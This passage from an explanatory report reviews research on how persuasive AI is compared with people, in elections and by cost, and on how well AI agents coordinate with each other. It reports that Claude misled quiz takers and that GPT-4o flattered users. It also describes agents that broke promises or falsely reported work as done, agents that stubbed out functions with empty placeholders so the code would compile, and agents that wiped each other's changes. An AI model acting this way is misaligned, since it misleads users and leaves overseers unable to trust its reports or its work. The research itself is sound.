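In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

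AI's effect had shrunk by about six-sevenths but was still 1.5 points larger than the human effect, which was now too small to detect. AI seems to have kept a larger share of its effect, 14% compared with 5% for people, but this comparison is very uncertain because the remaining effects were so small.

The earlier 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies are hard to combine because they used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect of a single conversation drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Because some of the effect lasted so long, participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

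The donation effect did not last. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and again decided how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

### Salespeople and debt collectors

AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. But all the participants had signed up for paid online studies, which gave them a reason to keep reading. People who would never volunteer for such a conversation might react differently. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

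One recent sales study, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), tested Javo, an AI sales agent, on 20 websites that already had staff answering customers by text chat. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a serious prospect, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. Javo therefore did about as well as staff, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation.

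These results call for a good deal of caution, partly because Tannenbaum, the only author, works for the company that makes Javo. Javo and the human staff may also have attracted different kinds of customer, since some visitors saw a greeting in Javo's chat window after 25 seconds, while the staff used each site's normal chat window. Randomly assigning all visitors does not remove that problem, because the figures cover only those who started a chat.

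AI has done worse by telephone, though the evidence is older. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender that used AI and human callers to chase late payments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days, then passed them to people. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers had. Human callers made up most of the difference within days of taking over, but a gap of about 0.8 points remained nearly a year later.

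Much of this data comes from around 2021, before current LLMs, and several of the AI's upgrades improved how well it understood speech. Today's systems would probably hold a better conversation. But one finding may not depend on the quality of the conversation. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and they were less likely to keep the promises they did make. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything. If so, AI could be better than people at changing opinions and still be worse at getting commitments.

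*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes an AI telephone sales agent. Its developers found it competitive with human sales staff on the routine parts of a call but weaker at complex persuasion.

AI's persuasiveness may also depend on whether people know they are talking to an AI. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI. Javo, however, introduced itself as an AI and still matched human staff, if Tannenbaum's figures are right. Attitudes may have changed as people got used to chatbots, or disclosure may matter less to a shopper who has chosen to open a chat than to someone who answers an unexpected call. The participants who argued with the AI about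 British policy were not told whether it was an AI, so the 2026 results don't show how large AI's lead would be if it were labeled.

### Speech

People should compete better with AI when they speak instead of typing. The debaters typed only about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, and most people talk several times faster. An AI cannot usefully talk faster than someone can listen. A 294-word message would take about two minutes to say aloud, and the listener could interrupt. If AI wins mainly by delivering more information, its lead should shrink in spoken conversation.

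Nobody has tested this prediction with the debaters or the canvassers, but *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in the UK on whether AI can shift opinions by voice. Participants rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views.

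When the researchers told GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved towards that view by 0.96 points relative to the control group, nearly a tenth of the scale. The researchers had not asked the model to persuade anyone. When they told it to maintain the opposite view, opinions moved the other way by 0.38 points. With no assigned view, it still moved opinions by 0.37 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough.

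An AI can change people's minds in both speech and text. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a skilled person would have done better. Frantzi and colleagues note that comparisons of voice-based AI with people are still rare.

In their experiment, GPT-4o flattered the user or avoided challenging them in about nine out of ten conversations. In those conversations, people felt they agreed with it more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. Research on human persuaders also gives little reason to expect much from voice and manner alone. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which careful, non-judgmental listening did not make a persuasive video conversation more effective.

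### People who know each other

The debaters and canvassers were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade, unlike a doctor advising a longtime patient about an operation or a woman talking to her brother about how to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already trusts.

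A person's trust in an AI can also grow or fade over time. The quiz takers followed Claude less as they gained experience with it. Chinese borrowers who had first heard from an AI caller were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. Both findings involve older systems, and both groups had reason for resentment, because Claude had misled the quiz takers on about half of the questions and the callers wanted money from the borrowers. An assistant that had given someone good advice for a year might gain trust instead.

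A fair test would let patients discuss the same decision with their own doctor, an unfamiliar doctor or an AI, and measure what they did several months later. The difference between the two doctors would show how much the relationship adds to persuasion. In existing experiments, AI has beaten skilled strangers who had to type by roughly 5 points, which could easily be less than the advantage a person's own doctor or sister has over a stranger.

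## How far could AI persuasion move a whole population?

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in their experiments, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Persuading a whole population is harder. A campaign has to reach people who are busy with something else and keep them talking, and the effect has to last through months of news and opposing arguments.

A simple formula combines these obstacles:

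average shift = share of people reached × initial effect × share of the effect that lasts

If a campaign got 5% of a country's adults to have one conversation each with an AI as persuasive as the ones in those experiments, average opinion would move by 0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.65 points on the 100-point scale immediately afterwards. Only 1.9 of the 12.9 points remained at the follow-up 5 to 10 months later, so the national shift would by then be 0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 points. To move the average by one point for that long, the campaign would need conversations with more than half of all adults.

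These points measure agreement with a policy, not votes. Someone who moves from 70 to 72 supported the policy before and still does, but a small average shift can also include some people who change sides. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it right after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

The formula leaves out rival campaigns. If the other side reached as many people with an equally good AI, the two effects would roughly cancel. If it instead used human persuaders with a remaining effect of 0.4 points, the AI campaign would be ahead by 0.05 × 1.5 ≈ 0.08 points.

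However, a campaign using human persuaders would struggle to reach even 5% of the public. In a country with 50 million adults, that means 2.5 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, they would take about 580,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for more than 300 people. Copies of an AI could hold many of these conversations at once, but the campaign would still have to find 2.5 million people willing to talk.

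### Trials around real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's choice of candidate. In the American trial, as Vargiu and Nai describe it in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), participants exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to each person's political preferences. They later ran similar trials in Canada and Poland. Below, the sample sizes for these two countries come from Scientific American, and the shifts there and all the figures on voting intentions come from The Star's *Studies* (2025).

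| Election | Participants | Shift on a 100-point scale | Changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | About 2 to 3 points | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | About 1,500 | Up to 10 points among the other side's supporters | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | About 2,100 | Up to 10 points among the other side's supporters | About 1 in 10 |

The largest shift, at least 10 points, was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in a trial with about 500 people. Fewer people probably had firm opinions about psychedelics than about Trump. In the presidential trial, roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

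If a campaign reached 5% of American voters and 1 in 25 of them switched to its candidate, it would win over 0.2% of the electorate. If those switches faded as quickly as the shifts in preference did, about 0.07% would remain after a month. A shift that small could decide only an extremely close election. David Rand, a senior author of the research, also noted in an email to AFP, quoted by The Star, that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

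According to Nature Asia, the participants talked to the AI knowing that it would try to persuade them. Voters outside an experiment can end the conversation, and they also hear from people who can correct the AI's false claims. Most of its claims were accurate, but in every country the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

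Still, a chatbot needs only a small effect to outperform conventional campaigning. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, citing *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018), which drew on 49 field experiments. Rand told Scientific American that the American chatbot effect was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

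Field experiments include many people who ignore a campaign, whereas Lin and colleagues measured the effect on people who had agreed to chat with a chatbot. A fair comparison has to test adverts and chatbots on the same kind of audience.

### What it costs to persuade someone

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparison in more than 10,000 Americans. Some watched a persuasive video or campaign advert, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The two methods were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

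Newer models have since proved more persuasive than adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which chatbots raised support for the same college policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 points for chatbots and 5.9 for an advert. The 5.9 figure is less reliable because a technical fault left the video page blank, so the researchers adapted a result from their earlier study.

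Claude was the most persuasive model. Telling models to give information, the most effective instruction in the 2025 study of 19 LLMs, made some models slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. Giving more facts may therefore not make every model more persuasive.

All these participants had to watch or chat. The 2025 study also estimated the cost of persuading people who are free to ignore the message. It priced adverts on YouTube and tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. Two used adverts on Meta's platforms, and one of those two offered a $1 reward. The third used Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

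| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert with a reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For the YouTube advert, that is $0.05/0.0005 = $100. A "person persuaded" here means one more supporter of the college policy, not one more vote for a candidate.

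Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation, so nearly all of the chatbot's cost came from getting people to talk to it. Newer models may cost more or less to run, but this would change only if they were far more expensive.

Chatbots look cheaper only because of the assumptions in the third column. The researchers asked 12 experts what share of an advert's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for adverts and made no reduction for chatbots. With the median answer, adverts would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any chatbot method. Some reduction for chatbots also seems fair, since the people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid survey-takers did.

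Newer models don't change the comparison with adverts much. If the initial effect rose from 13 to 20 points and the same share of it lasted, the chatbot costs would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $48, which is still several times the $7 for adverts.

Finding enough people to talk to a chatbot is harder still. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with the reward, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing this advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people, or 0.04% of the audience, even without any reduction for chatbots. The real figure might be lower, because a university ran the adverts and people tend to respond more to universities than to other organisations.

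### Attention or persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that research concentrates on how persuasive messages are when it should concentrate on how many people see them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, he argues, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The results above fit his argument. Immediately after the conversations about British policy, AI's effect was 1.8 times that of the human persuaders, so a campaign using human persuaders could match it by reaching 1.8 times as many people.

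Nyhan, Pan and colleagues are also sceptical of large effects. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), they expect that even if AI use becomes widespread, most people will still follow relatively little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They base this forecast on how people have treated political messages so far.

The strongest reply is that AI already has an audience, so a campaign might not need to find one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They add that campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and that volunteers already text back and forth with voters. An AI could replace those volunteers, and voters would not have to click on an advert to talk to it.

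A popular chatbot might influence its users even if nobody told it to. Potter, Lai and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) with 935 registered American voters. In a survey, each voter divided 100 points between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They then had five exchanges about politics with one of three LLMs and took the survey again. The researchers did not tell the LLMs to persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views.

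Suppose half of a country's adults used the same chatbot, and its slant moved each of them by a lasting 0.5 points. The average shift across all adults would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points, more than twice the 0.1 points from a campaign that reached 5% of adults with a much more persuasive AI. Users and researchers would struggle to notice such a small effect on each person.

People also return to chatbots, so the effects might build up over many conversations. They might also level off as people learn what the chatbot tends to argue, or as their views have less room to shift. The experiments on British policy followed up with participants months later but did not test repeated conversations with the same AI, so the formula can't simply multiply one conversation's effect by the number of conversations.

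If a familiar chatbot can influence people this way, the company that controls it matters more than any campaign that pays to use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access. Nyhan and colleagues similarly worry that governments that control AI development could build their preferred account of events into the models. Competition would limit this power where people use several chatbots with different slants, but would do little where one company or government controls most of them.

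### Campaigns and covert operations in 2026

Campaigns have started using AI to talk with people as well as to write adverts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use it to exchange texts with voters and other members of the public. Their sources include an NPR article on political text messages, a Convos case study of the Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and Anthropic's September report on AI misuse.

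SEE Check, a fact-checking network in south-eastern Europe, says state-backed operations, including Russian ones, use generative AI to write propaganda faster, translate it and flood websites with it. Some of that text could also end up in AI companies' training data, and so reach people through a chatbot they trust.

Producing more propaganda doesn't by itself attract more readers. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to help most with production and monitoring, especially for groups that previously lacked the staff. For such a group, even a weak campaign may be better than none. We can't infer how many people an operation persuaded from the fact that it used AI, since its messages might have reached very few people or mostly people who already agreed.

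### Do labels weaken the effect?

One proposed safeguard is to make campaigns disclose when a message comes from an AI. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), some participants talked to a version of Claude that claimed to be human, and others to a version that identified itself as an AI. The two versions' persuasive effects differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.018 points five weeks later, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a paper with a similar result for written messages, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2026).

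In the 2019 telephone experiment, however, disclosure cut sales of loan renewals by 80%. The borrowers could hang up as soon as they learned they were talking to a machine, whereas the survey participants were paid to stay. Labels may therefore do little to weaken an argument that someone reads to the end, but still discourage people from starting or continuing a conversation. If so, labels would reduce the share of people a campaign reaches, and experiments that pay people to stay would miss most of that effect.

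## Can AI systems work in teams with people and with one another?

Collaborators have to finish something together, and each one's work depends on what the others do. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that many people see the ability to collaborate as what makes humans unique, and they cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello. He calls this ability shared intentionality, meaning that people can form a joint goal, keep track of each other's part in it and act as a "we".

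Two friends cooking dinner for guests need several abilities besides cooking. They have to share the goal of making one meal, or they may make two desserts and no main course. It helps if each knows what the other knows, for instance that one of them has checked the guests' allergies. If one promises to buy rice, the other has to be able to rely on it. If "the small pan" means a different pan to each, they have to notice the misunderstanding and clear it up.

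People are far from perfect at pooling what they know. Psychologists have run many experiments in which each member of a group has some information that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by combining it. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of these experiments by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more time on what everyone already knew than on what only one member knew. These groups also found the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

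### People working with AI

Pairing people with AI does not always help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points.

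Doing better than both the person and the AI working alone is a demanding test for a team. Suppose an AI reads 90 of 100 medical scans correctly and a doctor reads 80 correctly. Working with the AI, the doctor overrules it on 15 scans. She is right on 5 of them and wrong on the other 10, so together they read 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 correctly, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

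Vaccaro and her co-authors found this pattern in general: combinations did better than either partner alone when people were stronger, and worse than AI alone when AI was stronger. Combining them also hurt performance on decision-making tasks, while results were better on tasks that involved creating something. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because AI has improved so much since. But the doctor's problem may get harder as AI improves, since she has to find the few remaining mistakes among many correct answers.

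*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment with professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, who were developing ideas for real products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. The journal version, which covers 791 people, reports that individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions.

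AI could therefore make up for the lack of a colleague on this kind of task. The experiment didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether the people added anything to what the AI would have produced. It also doesn't show that the AI shared their goal, because a person can get useful ideas from something that has no interest in whether the product succeeds.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025) shows that working with an AI can improve some parts of a job but not others. Ju randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent, and they made 11,024 adverts. Teams of a person and an AI made 50% more adverts per worker and wrote better text, but the human teams produced better images. Ju then ran the adverts on X, where people saw them about 5 million times. Better text brought more clicks per view, while better images lowered the cost of each click.

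The 50% gain is per human worker. A team of two people would still have made more adverts than one person with an AI, about four for every three, but they would have cost two wages instead of one. The adverts made with AI were also more alike. People who delegated more to the AI got better text but tended to produce more similar adverts, which could be a drawback for a company that wants a variety of ideas.

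### Two agents, one program

In those experiments, a person could decide what to do with the AI's work. When AI agents work with one another, there may be no person to combine their work. Researchers often study such teams with programming tasks, because they can run the program to see whether it works.

In CooperBench, two agents each add a feature to the same program. Khatua and colleagues made 652 of these tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent has its own copy of the program and receives only the description of its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's changes. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, the researchers also asked a single agent to add both features. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts of solved tasks.

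| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs of agents solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 30%, and its text gives about 50% for the leading models, but the counts support a figure close to 50%. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

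The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, and their messages reduced conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But messaging did not help the agents solve more tasks. Their average success rate was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without.

One of the failures helps explain why. Two agents were adding options to a function that sorts a list into groups. The first agent's option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" go in the same group, which they were supposed to do by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The second agent then reported that it had set the default to put them in separate groups, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

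Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the main cause of each. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had been told nothing. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions. The researchers suspect training is partly responsible, because developers teach models to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent in this test can't check anything its partner says about the partner's own copy.

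The benchmark includes no pairs of human programmers, so it doesn't measure how far behind people the agents are. The researchers say that human teams usually get more done when they add members, but Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Some pairs of agents worked well together. Either they divided the file into exact ranges of lines, or one agent offered two complete plans and the other picked one. The researchers had told the agents to divide files by line, but had not suggested offering a choice of plans. Investigators of a July 2026 incident also found that agents had coordinated on a large scale without being asked to. Current agents can therefore coordinate without instructions, but they don't do so reliably.

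### How one missing message can break a program

Suppose two agents are building an online shop. Agent A writes the function that looks up prices, and agent B writes the checkout, which adds £4.99 for delivery. Agent A stores prices in pence, so its function returns 1250 for a £12.50 mug. Agent B wrote the checkout for prices in pounds, so the customer's bill comes to £1,250 + £4.99 = £1,254.99 instead of £17.49.

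Each agent's tests pass. Agent A's tests check that the mug's price is 1250. Agent B does not have A's code, so its tests use a made-up price of 12.50 and get the expected total of 17.49. The agents edited different files, so the software that merges their work finds no conflict.

Agent A could have prevented this by telling Agent B that prices are in pence. But telling B helps only if B acts on it. B might promise to divide every price by 100, fail to do it and then report that the checkout is finished. Agent A can't see B's copy, so it can't tell that the report is wrong.

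A coordinating agent that assigns both jobs could choose the unit before either agent starts. An automated test of the whole shop could put a mug in the basket and check that the total is £17.49, which would catch the error whether it came from a missing message or a broken promise. The agents would still need to agree on who should fix it, because if A switches to pounds and B also starts dividing by 100, the bill will come to about £5.12.

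### Do coordinators and tests help?

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these remedies in cases where two developers each send an agent to change the same program without knowing about the other. Some pairs of requests were like the shop, with separate parts that had to fit together. Others clashed because both agents had to change the same code, and the program would work only if someone wrote a version that met both requests.

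The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Parts that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| A coordinating agent with two helpers | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, each with tests for its own request | 38% | Not tested |
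| One agent with both requests and all the tests | 98% | 100% |

The coordinating agent wrote no code. It had both requests and passed one to each helper, and this closed most of the gap between two unaware agents and one agent. Working in turn helped about as much, because the second agent could read the first one's finished code. Neither solution suits a company with thousands of developers, because someone would have to collect all their requests for a single coordinator, or each agent would have to wait for all the others.

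Messages helped much less. The best messaging system reached success rates of 32% and 77%, and on clashing requests it cost more than twice as much as a single agent. When the researchers also gave each agent its partner's full request, success rose to 56% and 83%. The agents may have failed to tell each other what mattered, but the researchers also told both agents to solve the two problems together, so either one could have done most of the work.

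Tests for each agent's own request helped, but they did not check whether the two agents' changes worked together. In 58% of the failures on clashing requests, each agent's changes passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed both sets. When the parts had to fit together, 53% of failures involved changes that merged without trouble but used mismatched names, function calls or data formats.

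Agents working in turn also overwrote each other's work. They did so in 30% of hand-offs when they could see the editing history, which showed who had changed what, and in 15% when they couldn't. In the transcripts, they seemed to mistake the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task. A human programmer might make the same mistake, but could ask a colleague what the change was for.

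Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model, and newer ones may coordinate better. But models other than Claude have the same problem. Three of them, each tested with two kinds of agent software, averaged 60% on pairs of clashing requests when one agent handled both, and 19% when two agents worked at once.

A shared to-do list can solve the simpler problem of two agents doing the same job. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a list on which agents claim tasks for a limited time. With it, the share of completed work that repeated another agent's task fell from 78% to zero. However, the researchers had built the tool they were testing, and agents using such a list could still make different assumptions, such as whether prices are in pounds or pence.

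### When each agent has part of the answer

Groups of LLMs have trouble pooling information and, according to *Consilience*, repeat many of the failures of human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts psychologists' experiments on human groups into tests for AI and adds new ones, for a total of 65. In each test, the agents have to reach a decision together, and each holds a clue that the others don't have.

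*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on mathematical tasks with exact answers. All the agents in a team ran the same model. In one task, each agent receives part of a long list of numbers and has to report the largest number in the whole list. Averaged over all tasks and team sizes, teams running DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

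Teams did much worse when the agents needed more from one another. DeepSeek scored 62% on tasks such as finding the largest number, where one agent can collect a short answer from each of the others, but 12% on tasks such as sorting the whole list, where any agent may need data from any other. No team of 50 or more agents completed a task of the second kind.

The researchers measured what teamwork cost by comparing each team with a single agent that had all the data:

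cost of coordination = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time and a team succeeds 60% of the time, the team's relative loss is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25, or 25%. With GPT-OSS-120B, teams of just two lost between 15% and 49% by this measure.

Liu and Yang's team concluded that agents often collect the information they need but fail to combine it. They based this on DeepSeek's scores on the easier tasks, which were 88% when near misses counted as correct and 62% when they did not. This evidence is indirect, because a near miss could also come from an agent that never received one of the numbers. The three models tested are also much less capable than the best current ones.

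### Which jobs benefit from more agents?

Extra agents can help much only when a job is easy to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Teams did best on financial analysis. With a coordinating agent, they scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for an agent working alone. One member could look up company filings while another searched the news, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

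Teams of agents did worst at making objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent scored 56.8%, and the four kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the stock of materials. Neither took any effort to find, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

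Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, which most of the models could do fairly well alone, every kind of team scored slightly lower than a single agent. If this pattern holds, many jobs will stop benefiting from a team of agents as models improve. The pattern is loose, however, because the researchers' formula accounted for only about 37% of the variation in scores.

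Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer than a single agent did. That makes the comparison fair, but companies often add agents to use more computing power on a job and finish it sooner, and the experiment doesn't show how well that works.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

The most impressive case of many agents finishing a job together is the translation of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Until 2026, most of Bun was written in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He set up about 50 workflows, programs that hand out jobs to agents and collect the results, and up to 64 agents worked at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed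 about a year. At Anthropic's normal prices, the work would have cost around $165,000.

Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in reporting success. But outsiders can check some of his account. Anthropic has used the new version of Bun in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

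The agents had very little to negotiate because the old program already determined what each part of the new one should do. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide that every agent could read. Other agents worked out when the program should release each piece of memory and saved the results in a table. Later agents could then rely on earlier agents' decisions, though this is far more limited than accumulating knowledge across generations of agents.

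The workflows also limited contact between the agents. The first complete translation had about 16,000 errors, which a workflow sorted by section of the program and divided among the 64 agents. For each batch, one agent corrected the errors, two others checked the corrections for mistakes, and a fourth applied the reviewers' suggestions. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, so that its explanations could not persuade them.

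When the agents did have to share a folder, they got in each other's way. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent set aside the folder's unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then a command wiped them. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to ban such commands, and later split the agents between four copies of the project. He also wanted the agents to make every section compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program. They replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. He fixed this by giving the reviewers a stricter rule.

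Bun's tests already included more than a million automated checks, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The agents relied on them to find which parts were still broken, and Sumner relied on them to know when the job was done. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23.

Nobody has tried the same port without Sumner and the tests, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the coordination came from them. Sumner chose the goal, decided how to divide the work and stepped in when the agents interfered with one another. Claude wrote the guide, the workflows and the code, and reviewed the results. This was close to the arrangement in which one agent had both requests and all the tests, where Opus 4.8 succeeded almost every time. It had little in common with two agents trying to work out each other's plans through messages.

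Human programmers also depend on managers, written rules and tests, so agents can depend on them too and still count as good collaborators. A fairer question is whether agents could set up this kind of organisation and repair it when it breaks down. In the Bun project, Claude did much of the setting up after Sumner told it what he wanted, but Sumner was the one who noticed the breakdowns.

The project also depended on good tests. Sumner counts 19 new faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, a line of Zig both carried out a step and checked that it had worked. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version of a program that goes out to users, so that version skipped the step while the developers' own version still worked.

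## Do AI systems learn from human culture and add to it, or only pass it on?

The agents that translated Bun started with a working program and its tests, which programmers had spent several years writing. People nearly always build on others' work too. An engineer who designs a bridge uses arithmetic, steel and cranes, and could not have invented all of them in one lifetime.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the psychologist Michael Tomasello think people succeed mainly through cultural learning, which means acquiring knowledge or skill from others instead of working it out alone, and that this explains most of what is special about human intelligence. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, summarise Henrich's view that humans can live in so many habitats because of tools and institutions that built up over generations, not because individuals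 are so clever. Researchers call this build-up cumulative culture.

Tomasello compares human cultural learning to a ratchet, a device that turns one way and does not slip back. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, and different troops fish for termites in different ways. But as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, Tomasello thinks only humans build on what the previous generation learned and keep making progress.

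If he is right, LLMs have a head start, because they train on far more human writing than anyone could read. But culture accumulates only if learners also add to it, which a system that only passed on what it had read would not do.

### Small children and apes

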